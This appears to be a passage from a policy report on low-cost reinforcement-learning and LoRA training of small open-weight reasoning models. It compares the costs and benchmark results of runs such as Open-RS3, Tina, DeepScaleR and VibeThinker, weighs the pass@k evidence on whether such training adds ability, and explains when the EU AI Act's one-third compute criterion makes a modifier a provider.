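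Open-RS2 used 7,000 problems, including 1,000 easier ones, and a slightly shorter limit. Its AMC score reached 80 before also declining. For Open-RS3, Dang and Ngo kept the 7,000 problems but rewarded shorter correct answers more and told the model to reply only in English. This model scored 46.7 on AIME 2024, against 28.8 for the starting model. They put the cost of a run at $42.

Dang and Ngo took their final models from early in training, after 100 steps for Open-RS1 and 50 for Open-RS2 and Open-RS3. At the speed of the first experiment, which covered 500 steps in 24 hours, 50 steps would take less than two and a half hours and cost about $4. But they knew where to stop only because they had trained past that point and tested the model along the way. Open-RS2 was trained in almost the same way as Open-RS3 but scored only 30.0 on AIME 2024, so luck may account for some of Open-RS3's headline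 score.

DeepScaleR, from another Berkeley group, started from the same model but cost much more to train, an estimated $3,629 according to Dang and Ngo. Training used 40,000 problems with 16 rollouts each and, as *R^3* (2026) describes, allowed longer traces as it went on. A short limit reduces the compute needed for early steps, and a later increase allows the longer reasoning that harder problems need. DeepScaleR's published score on AIME 2024 is 43.1, lower than Open-RS3's.

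Single scores on 30 questions are a poor way to compare these models. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, retested them with the same software and settings:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.3 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 41.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 43.3 | 20.0 | 83.0 | 46.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 36.7 | 26.7 | 87.8 | 48.7 |

Open-RS3 beat its starting model by one question on AIME 2025 and by two out of 500 on MATH500. DeepScaleR improved more evenly across the tests. Averaged over all six tests, the $42 Open-RS3 run achieved about two thirds of the gain of DeepScaleR, which cost more than 80 times as much. Most of Open-RS3's gain came from a single exam.

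ProRL, from Nvidia, tested whether a small model keeps improving if training continues for much longer. It used the drift penalty to keep training stable and periodically reset the reference model, much as DeepSeek had done. ProRL's published scores are 48.1 on AIME 2024 and 33.3 on AIME 2025, a moderate improvement on DeepScaleR's 43.1 and 31.5. Whether the longer training taught the model anything new is disputed.

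### Training a small add-on instead of the whole model

Memory is often a tighter limit for a small group than computing time. In ordinary training, the chips must hold each parameter's value, its gradient (which indicates how to change it) and two running averages used to set the size of each change. With common settings, this takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 112 gigabytes before it processes any text, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100.

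Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices U and V and uses

W′ = W + UV

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 32, U has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and V has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, U and V have about 262,000 entries, or 1.6 per cent as many as W. Modifiers often add such pairs to only some of the model's matrices, so the share of the whole model is even smaller.

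The frozen weights need only about 2 bytes each, because training stores no gradients or running averages for them. The 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes 14 gigabytes, and an add-on with 0.5 per cent as many parameters takes roughly another half a gigabyte. The text being processed also takes up memory. The modifier can publish the add-on as a small separate file or merge it into the weights.

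LoRA saves much less computation than memory. Each training step still runs every token through the full model and works backward through the frozen weights. LoRA skips only the calculation of how to change those weights, which is about a third of the arithmetic in a training step. Generating the rollouts takes as much computation as it does without LoRA.

Wang and colleagues used LoRA to train their Tina models on two Nvidia L40S chips, rented for about $1 an hour each. They started from the same DeepSeek student and reused the problems and rewards of earlier projects, including Open-RS and DeepScaleR. Their best model scored 43.3 on AIME 2024, where the starting model scored 23.3. It cost $9, with $8 spent on training and $1 on testing. Wang and colleagues suspect that LoRA works well here because the model mainly has to learn a format for its reasoning and can keep the knowledge it already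 has.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the change is small enough to fit in such an add-on. The researchers used only 100 problems to train LoRA add-ons to imitate four models that others had trained with reinforcement learning. The add-ons had 0.27 to 0.49 per cent as many parameters as the starting models, meaning the models before reinforcement learning. With the add-ons, the starting models matched the accuracy of the trained models on MATH500 and on a set of elementary word problems.

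### Stronger results for a few thousand dollars

The best-documented result at a slightly higher budget comes from Weibo, a Chinese social media company. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe building VibeThinker-1.5B from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They fine-tuned it on reasoning traces, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. The two stages took about 3,900 H800 GPU-hours, which they price at $7,800.

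During fine-tuning, the researchers looked for versions of the model that found a correct answer at least once in several attempts, and averaged the weights of the best ones in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, rather than simply keeping the version with the highest score. A model that tries many approaches gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce. The researchers' version of GRPO gives the most weight to problems the model solves about half the time.

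VibeThinker-1.5B scored 80.3 on AIME 2024 and 74.4 on AIME 2025, each averaged over 64 attempts per question. Its base model had scored 6.7 and 4.3. VibeThinker's AIME scores are slightly higher than those of the original R1, which is more than 400 times as large. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge of science, VibeThinker scored 46.7 and R1 scored 71.5. VibeThinker's training combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

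| Run | Starting model | Data | Hardware | Estimated cost | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 3-billion-parameter base model | Countdown, multiplication | – | $30 | – | – |
| SimpleRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 problems | 24 A100s, 36 hours | $1,633 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 40,000 problems | 8 A100s, 240 hours | $3,629 | 28.8 | 43.1 |
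| Open-RS3 | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 7,000 problems | 4 A40s, 24 hours | $42 | 28.8 | 46.7 |
| Tina (best) | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | Reused from earlier projects | 2 L40S chips | $9 | 23.3 | 43.3 |
| ProRL | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | – | – | – | 28.5 | 48.1 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Traces, then mathematics and code | H800s, 3,900 chip-hours | $7,800 | 6.7 | 80.3 |

Dang and Ngo estimated the costs for SimpleRL and DeepScaleR. The same student has different scores before training because each project used a different test.

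Weibo's next model has the strongest mathematics scores of any small model in this group. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 94.3 on AIME 2026, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. In recent programming contests, 123 of the model's 128 first submissions passed. It scored 70.2 on GPQA Diamond, behind the best large models. Its training was considerably more elaborate than its predecessor's. It included traces from strong teacher models, separate reinforcement learning for mathematics, programming and science with traces of up to 64,000 tokens, and another round of fine-tuning on the model's own best solutions. The model is also twice as large, so training it very likely cost more than the $7,800 spent on its predecessor.

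Other projects in 2026 kept closer to the original low budgets. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (October 2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 11 hours and 16 minutes. The trained model averaged 3.2 points higher than Open-RS3 on five mathematics tests. It also beat ordinary GRPO in the same study by 6.0 points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.6), which is a more informative comparison. The two methods took nearly the same time to train, so modifiers can get better results from the same hardware as published methods improve.

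Akgül and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning loop altogether. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, generates a few hundred rollouts once, finds the points where the model spread its probability over several possible continuations, and trains it to make the choices that led to correct answers more often. On six mathematics tests, the resulting models matched or beat models trained with full reinforcement learning, and their training used tens of problems and took minutes on one chip. The researchers estimate that this cuts the training cost by a factor of about a thousand.

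Small-scale reinforcement learning has also spread beyond mathematics. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) describes its use on a model that searches for several pieces of evidence and combines them. The training took about two and a half days on four RTX 3090 gaming graphics cards, or about 10 card-days.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a research agent that cost about $1,700 to train, including 750 A100-hours of reinforcement learning and $180 for access to commercial models. Research reports have no single correct answer, so the reward was based on how well each report met detailed marking criteria. After 140 training steps, the agent matched the average score of DR Tulu, an earlier agent that needed 1,900 steps and more than $30,000. Most of the saving came from better feedback on each rollout.

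### What the headline costs leave out

Published cost figures usually cover one successful run. Wang and colleagues, unusually, also report what the rest of their work cost. Their best model cost $9, but all the experiments in their paper cost $526, almost 60 times as much. About a quarter of that total went on testing. The total excludes much of the trial and error behind their settings, because they copied most of them from earlier projects.

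Failed attempts can matter even more in larger projects. The successful reinforcement learning runs for *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 chip-hours, and the failed ones added 775. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that its developers had to run each stage of post-training several times with different settings, because there is little theory for predicting which settings will work.

Cost estimates differ even for a single run. Dang and Ngo list DeepScaleR at 1,920 A100-hours and $3,629, while Xu and Zhou's group lists it at 3,800 A100-hours and $4,500. The second estimate has about twice the hours but assumes a much lower price per hour. Dollar figures from different papers therefore allow only rough comparisons.

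The cost of the starting model is a much larger omission. *Olmo 3* quotes $5.576 million for training DeepSeek V3, the starting model for R1, which is about 19 times the published cost of R1 itself. Open-RS, DeepScaleR and Tina started from a model that had also been trained by distillation. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scores about 28.5 on AIME 2024 and its base model scores 6.7, so distillation supplied some 22 points before the cheap runs began, slightly more than the 18 that Open-RS3 added.

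Counting chip-hours also leaves out the cost of staff. According to Tom's Hardware, machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the claimed cost of about $5 million for training DeepSeek's V3 excluded research staff, infrastructure and electricity. He estimated DeepSeek's annual operating costs at between $500 million and more than $1 billion.

Lambert's objection is strong when applied to the cost of building a company like DeepSeek, but it matters less for someone repeating a published run. The rental price of a chip normally includes the hardware and electricity, and the modifier gets the starting model, the problems and often the code for free. That leaves the modifier's own time and any failed runs. Computing would probably cost tens or hundreds of dollars for a careful copy of Open-RS or Tina, and could easily cost thousands for a new method.

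## Do cheap runs add ability or bring out what the released model already had?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does to a released model. Some think it only raises the chance that the model gives answers it could already produce. For example, a model that used to solve a problem once in 50 attempts may solve it nearly every time after training, which raises its test score even though it could already find the solution. Others think that long enough training on suitable problems enables a model to find solutions it could not have produced before. Both views predict a higher score on an ordinary test, so researchers needed a different measure to tell them apart.

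### Giving the model many attempts

That measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves one of them 20 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average scores are then:

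| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model looks four times as good when each model gets one attempt, but the untrained model does almost twice as well when each gets a hundred, because training removed the rare solution to the second problem.

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers sample n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k answers would include at least one of them:

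1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 8 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 4, the result is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79. This estimate is much less noisy than sampling only 4 answers and recording whether any is correct.

### Where the starting models overtake

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after training. They tested mostly Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

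The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts, and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves with GRPO, using 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500:

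| Training steps | Competition problems, 1 attempt | Competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain with one attempt came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss with 256 attempts came later. At step 150, the trained model was slightly ahead of the starting model on MATH500 with 256 attempts. The cheapest runs stop early (Open-RS3 after 50 steps), so the models they produce may lose little of what the starting model could do.

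The trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had missed. On AIME 2024, a starting model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

One objection is that a model can get the right answer by guessing. A program that printed random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would have a 64 per cent chance of printing the right answer to an AIME question at least once in 1,024 attempts. A starting model is better at guessing than a trained one because its answers are more varied. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the questions that a model could guess, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of the rest. The starting model gave valid reasoning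 for five of six questions (they left out one unclear case), and the trained model for four of six.

Those numbers are too small to draw much from. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where the results are better evidence because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student kept scoring well above its starting model as the number of attempts grew, so Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher model can pass on new ways of reasoning. But that student learned from 800,000 examples, so the result doesn't show that a dataset as small as LIMO's adds anything new.

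### Training for longer

Nvidia's ProRL is the best-known challenge to this view. It argues that reinforcement learning can add a good deal of ability in areas that pre-training covered poorly, if training runs long enough. Its evidence comes largely from puzzles on which the starting model did badly.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares four authors with ProRL, used a more demanding test. It allowed up to 16,384 attempts per question and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. It also corrected the puzzle scores for a bias against the starting model, which often wrote its answers in a form that the checking program rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. ProRL had learned the expected form by training on the same puzzle collection.

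Even after that correction, ProRL did far better than the starting model with one attempt. On a hard version of graph colouring, in which connected points must get different colours, ProRL scored 96 per cent and the starting model 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the starting model 4 per cent. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model scored higher, at 40 per cent to ProRL's 30.

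ProRL did keep its lead on three puzzles, up to the largest number of attempts in each test. Across about 3,400 questions in all subjects, its second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Luck explains some of both counts, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may easily fail to solve it in the next several thousand, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them.

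Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which somewhat supports the idea that reinforcement learning adds more where pre-training was thin. But the second version also lost 113 questions outside mathematics. Wu and colleagues found net losses for every model in their main comparison, although the losses were tiny for the 14-billion-parameter models.

Some of Wu and colleagues' results at the largest numbers of attempts are hard to interpret. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts per question, the starting model solved 93.3 per cent of the questions and ProRL's first version solved 83.3 per cent. Random guessing would solve nearly all of them with that many attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false successes can distort results at this scale. They also cite work by Xumeng Wen and colleagues, who count an answer only if its reasoning is correct and find that reinforcement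 learning then looks better.

Longer training also has limits. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes got worse.

### Old skills in new combinations

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this prevents ordinary training from taking a model beyond its starting abilities, because the problems that most need a new approach provide no feedback. It proposes a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems, so that the model has something to learn from as it works up to the hard ones.

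"Never solves" is a matter of degree, though. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model will solve the whole problem 36 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the full solution.

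*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, an arithmetic game also used in TinyZero. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with structures absent from training.

*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the other. After training on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4 per cent on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3 per cent after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent.

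The choice of problems matters at least as much as the amount of training. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on separate skills did little or nothing for tasks that required switching between them, while training on combined tasks clearly helped. The *Composition-RL* and Countdown results show that a modifier can get more out of the same model by arranging the problems differently, but they don't prove that the starting model would fail if given thousands of attempts.

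*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the other side, because the researchers controlled which methods the model knew beforehand. They invented a form of arithmetic with scrambled symbols and taught three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems in it. One worked forward from the start, one worked backward from the result, and one did either at random. Each method suited different problems. All three versions scored about 80 per cent on short problems.

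They then used GRPO on longer problems. The model that knew both methods learned which to use and reached at least 95 per cent. The model that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60 per cent, and the backward-only model at about 50. Both of these models got better at applying the method they knew, but neither discovered the other one. The training used LoRA, 1,024 problems and at most 1,000 steps, so it was similar in scale to the cheap runs people do on public models.

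*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats the loss of rare solutions as a fault in current training methods. It attributes the loss to training that settles too soon on one approach to problems the starting model solves only occasionally. The paper's fix is meant to preserve such solutions, and the paper doesn't claim that it discovers new ones.

On present evidence, a run costing tens of dollars mostly makes existing skills more reliable. Longer training and well-chosen combinations can let a model do particular tasks it realistically couldn't do before. The case that training adds something from outside the model is strongest for distillation.

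### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning should need correct feedback to teach a model new mathematics. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues tested whether models improve without it by rewarding them at random or for wrong answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math models still improved substantially. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model.

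One possible explanation is that the model had seen the test questions and their answers during pre-training, which researchers call contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that training with such rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers, and claims to have found the network layers responsible. But its method counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and a model that had learned to solve the question would show the same change.

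*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on memorisation, noting that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. The paper argues that with random rewards, the clipping in the update rule mainly changes how varied the model's output is. Less variety can raise a score without any learning, because a model's most common answer is often better than its average answer, as it was for R1-Zero.

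Test dates allow a rough check for contamination. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024, after that year's AIME but before the 2025 exam. In the retest by Wang and colleagues, Open-RS3 gained far more on the older exam than on the newer one. This would be expected if the older exam had leaked, although luck could also explain it. DeepScaleR gained almost as much on the newer exam as on the older one, so memorised questions probably explain little of its improvement. VibeThinker-1.5B gained 70 points on AIME 2025. Its base model predates that exam and could not have memorised it, but the data for VibeThinker's later training could have included the questions.

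Either explanation counts against reading every gain on a Qwen model as new ability. It also makes results from other model families more valuable.

### How much of the gain survives retesting

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* retested small models under the same conditions. Scores changed with the random seed (the number that determines a model's random choices), the prompt format and even the hardware. Most gains from reinforcement learning were well below the published figures, while gains from fine-tuning on reasoning traces held up better.

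Dang and Ngo report that Open-RS3 surpassed o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by 46.7 to 44.6 on AIME 2024. This headline claim depends on one test, and the 2.1-point lead is equivalent to about 0.6 of a question. They took o1-preview's score from OpenAI and did not test the two models side by side.

Their other results don't support the claim either. On MATH500, o1-preview scored 85.5 and Open-RS3 84.4. Open-RS1 and Open-RS2 each got five fewer AIME 2024 questions right than Open-RS3. When Wang and colleagues retested Open-RS3, it scored 43.3, slightly below OpenAI's figure for o1-preview.

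The gains from cheap runs are still real. DeepScaleR improved on all the tests in that comparison, and the jump from ordinary Qwen models to good distilled ones is many times larger than the noise. But a regulator shouldn't take a single AIME score as proof that a $42 run made a small model as good as a commercial one.

### From mathematics to other fields

Reasoning training can improve habits that are useful in many subjects, such as checking each step, but it supplies few facts. Wu and colleagues tested ProRL on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It answered 18.0 per cent of them correctly at least once in 2,048 attempts, compared with 23.3 per cent for its starting model. On SciBench, which has university-level science problems, ProRL scored 90.5 per cent and its starting model 94.1 per cent. VibeThinker-1.5B's weak GPQA Diamond score fits this pattern.

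Neither Yue and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested the abilities that worry governments most, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A rise in AIME scores is weak evidence about either ability. How much cheap training adds to such abilities probably depends on whether a computer can check the result.

In computer security, a program can often check whether an attack works by running it on a test system. A modifier could therefore train a model directly on security problems, without relying on skills transferring from mathematics. But an attacker with such a check could also run the original model many times and keep the attacks that work. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Training would then mostly save the attacker time and computing costs, unless it enabled long attacks that would otherwise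 almost never succeed.

In laboratory work, by contrast, a failed attempt may use up weeks and materials, so someone following a model's instructions can't try a thousand versions. Training that makes the right answer more likely on the first attempt would help that person a great deal, even if the model could already produce that answer. But reinforcement learning is harder to apply when results can't be checked quickly, and a small model may lack the relevant biology knowledge entirely. Distillation could supply some of that knowledge, but only if the teacher model has it and includes it in its outputs.

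### What the original developer could have known

If cheap training only brings out ability, the original developer could have estimated a rough ceiling on that ability before release by sampling many answers. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the starting model solved 69.1 per cent of the competition problems with 256 attempts, while the trained models solved at most 28.3 per cent with one attempt. A developer who had planned for the higher figure would have overestimated what this training could achieve. The case for regulating each modifier would then be weaker, because the risk was present at release and one developer could test for it on behalf of thousands of modifiers.

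That argument depends on having an automatic check. A developer can sample 256 answers to a mathematics problem for very little money, but experts would have to read 256 laboratory protocols to check them. The developer may find it easier to do some cheap training itself and test the result. Even then, it has to choose which skills to train, and modifiers may choose others.

If training creates new ability, the original developer could not fully foresee it, and the modifier is the first person able to test the finished model. That is a reason to put some duties on modifiers. But compute may not be the right trigger for those duties, since the two groups of models in *Composition-RL* differed mainly in how the researchers arranged the training problems.

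A developer releasing a model's weights can expect better teachers for distillation to appear later, but it cannot measure in advance how much they will improve the model. Alibaba could have fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math on the best reasoning traces available in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and used its traces to turn the same base models into much stronger reasoners.

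## When does EU law make a modifier a provider, and what must a provider then do?

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's rough test is whether a model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The rules apply only to providers, so someone who trains a released model further has duties under them only if they become the provider of the resulting model.

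The Act's articles don't set conditions for when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the resulting model. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles, acknowledges that people may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but it gives no conditions either. The Commission proposed some in its guidelines of 18 July 2025, two weeks before providers' duties began to apply.

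### Significant change and the one-third criterion

Under the European Commission's test, someone who modifies an AI model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, for example to public health or security. The Commission drew on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

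The guidelines don't define how large a change has to be. Instead they use compute as an indicator, and a modification crosses the line when

C_modification > ⅓ × C_original

The guidelines' annex sets out which computation counts. If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute the original model took to train, and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the right-hand side with a fixed value. The value depends on whether the original is a systemic-risk model, one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities.

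| Original model | Substitute threshold | H100-hours at 50 per cent utilisation | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model | ⅓ × 10²⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.9 million | $3.7 million |
| Other general-purpose model | ⅓ × 10²³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 19,000 | $37,000 |

Each substitute threshold is a third of the compute at which its category begins, so it is usually lower than a third of the model's true compute. If a model without systemic risk took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a modifier who knows this has a threshold of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while one who can't find out has a threshold 60 times lower. A developer that conceals its training compute can therefore leave its modifiers with a much lower threshold. This should be uncommon for open-weight models, because anyone can count the parameters and, if the number of training tokens is published, estimate the compute with the 6·P·D formula.

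The Commission expects a modification above the compute threshold to change the model enough to justify giving the modifier a provider's duties. Public authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know about the change, so the modifier should document it. That much training also implies a lot of new data, which may raise copyright questions. For a systemic-risk model, the Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, so the modifier has to assess it.

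These are reasons to treat large modifications as significant, but they don't show that smaller ones are insignificant. Most people would call LIMO's gain from 817 examples a significant change in mathematical capability.

### Why the threshold depends on the original model

A fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the model. Training on a given set of examples takes about ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters, so modifiers of large models would cross a fixed line much sooner. The European Commission chose a relative threshold to avoid this. With the 6·P·D formula, the criterion becomes

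6 · P · D_modification > ⅓ × 6 · P · D_original

The number of parameters P is the same on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

D_modification > ⅓ × D_original

For ordinary fine-tuning, the criterion therefore compares amounts of training text. If developers trained a model on 3 trillion tokens, a modifier must train it on more than 1 trillion to meet the criterion, whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 100 billion.

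The threshold still depends on how much data the original developer trained the model on. If one model was trained on 1 trillion tokens and another of the same size on 15 trillion, a modifier who trains both on the same 500 billion tokens becomes the provider of the first but not the second. The guidelines don't explain why the same new training should matter less for a model that has already seen more text. Extra data may change a well-trained model less, but LIMO's examples worked much better on the Qwen model with the stronger pre-training in mathematics.

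The criterion also applies only to downstream modifiers. If the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model at a later point in its lifecycle, however much compute the training uses. The Commission explains on its AI Act Service Desk, a website that answers questions about the law, that it found no good boundary between new versions and new models. For legal certainty, it therefore treats everything one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model. On this reading, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would be a single model, but DeepSeek's distilled models would fall under the one-third criterion because they started from models by Alibaba and Meta.

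The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute. It also says its approach may change as technology and the market evolve.

### Could a much smaller run count?

A modification that dramatically changed a model's capabilities with little compute could, in principle, still make the modifier a provider, because the one-third compute figure is an "indicative criterion" for significant change. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission states that each case will always need its own assessment. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

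The Commission's guidelines state that a model below 10²³ FLOP may exceptionally count as general-purpose if it is capable enough, but the section on modifiers does not say the same about changes below the one-third compute threshold. Lawyers nevertheless read it as allowing similar exceptions. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says that criteria other than compute could also make a change significant enough. CMS describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb and significant change as the core test.

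The European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines is much more categorical than the guidelines themselves. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Read alone, that sentence implies that a smaller run can never make a modifier a provider. Press coverage repeated this simpler version, including The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The answers on the AI Act Service Desk still call the threshold "indicative".

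The drafting history supports the more flexible reading. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final guidelines with the Commission's consultation draft. Under the draft, a modifier who used more than a third of the original compute automatically became the provider. The final text keeps the one-third threshold but treats it as an indicator.

In practice, a modifier well below the compute threshold faces little risk of enforcement at present. The Commission would find it awkward to penalise someone who had relied on its FAQ, and it has repeatedly told modifiers that most fine-tuning won't make them providers. It might also argue that a large gain in mathematics alone isn't a significant change to a general-purpose model. Neither point would bind a court or stop the Commission from announcing a stricter approach for the future.

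The European Commission can amend or withdraw its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) whenever experience or technology makes a review necessary, but it doesn't appear to have done so. On 1 May 2026, the download page still showed a publication date of 18 July 2025 and listed no amendment. The Commission can also adjust the Act's 10²⁵ threshold through a separate legal act, which would also change the substitute figure for systemic-risk models.

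### What a modifier must do above the line

Modifiers who become providers have the same kinds of duties as any other provider, but the duties that apply to ordinary general-purpose models cover only the modification. Recital 109 of the Act gives the example of adding information about the changes, including new sources of training data, to the existing technical documentation.

| Duty | Ordinary modified model | Ordinary modified model, free and open-source | Modified systemic-risk model |
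|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

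The technical documentation describes how the modifier trained and tested the model. The modifier gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The second set of information is for companies that want to build the model into a product and need to understand what it can and can't do.

Under the copyright policy, a provider has to respect the wishes of rights holders who have reserved their works from automated data mining. For a modifier, both the policy and the public summary of training data concern only the data used in the modification, so the summary wouldn't have to describe pre-training data that the modifier has never seen. For reasoning training, the relevant data would be the problems and any traces. Muennighoff and colleagues published the whole s1 dataset, so summarizing it would have taken them little extra work.

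Modifiers who release their model under a free and open-source licence need only the copyright policy and the data summary, unless it is a systemic-risk model. Under the European Commission's interpretation, the licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies to get a separate licence once they exceed a certain number of users. Proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses are acceptable. A modifier who has to pass on a disqualifying term from the original model's licence would presumably lose the exemption.

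The modifier also can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. Offering it only through a website that shows paid advertisements counts as charging, but selling optional support alongside freely downloadable weights doesn't. Finally, the modifier must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. Many research groups that publish cheaply trained reasoning models already do most of this.

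### When the original is a systemic-risk model

If someone modifies a systemic-risk model and crosses the compute threshold, the Commission presumes that the result is a systemic-risk model too. The modifier must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests designed to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. An open-source licence doesn't exempt them from these duties. The guidelines limit the documentation, copyright and data duties to the modification, but don't limit the safety duties in this way.

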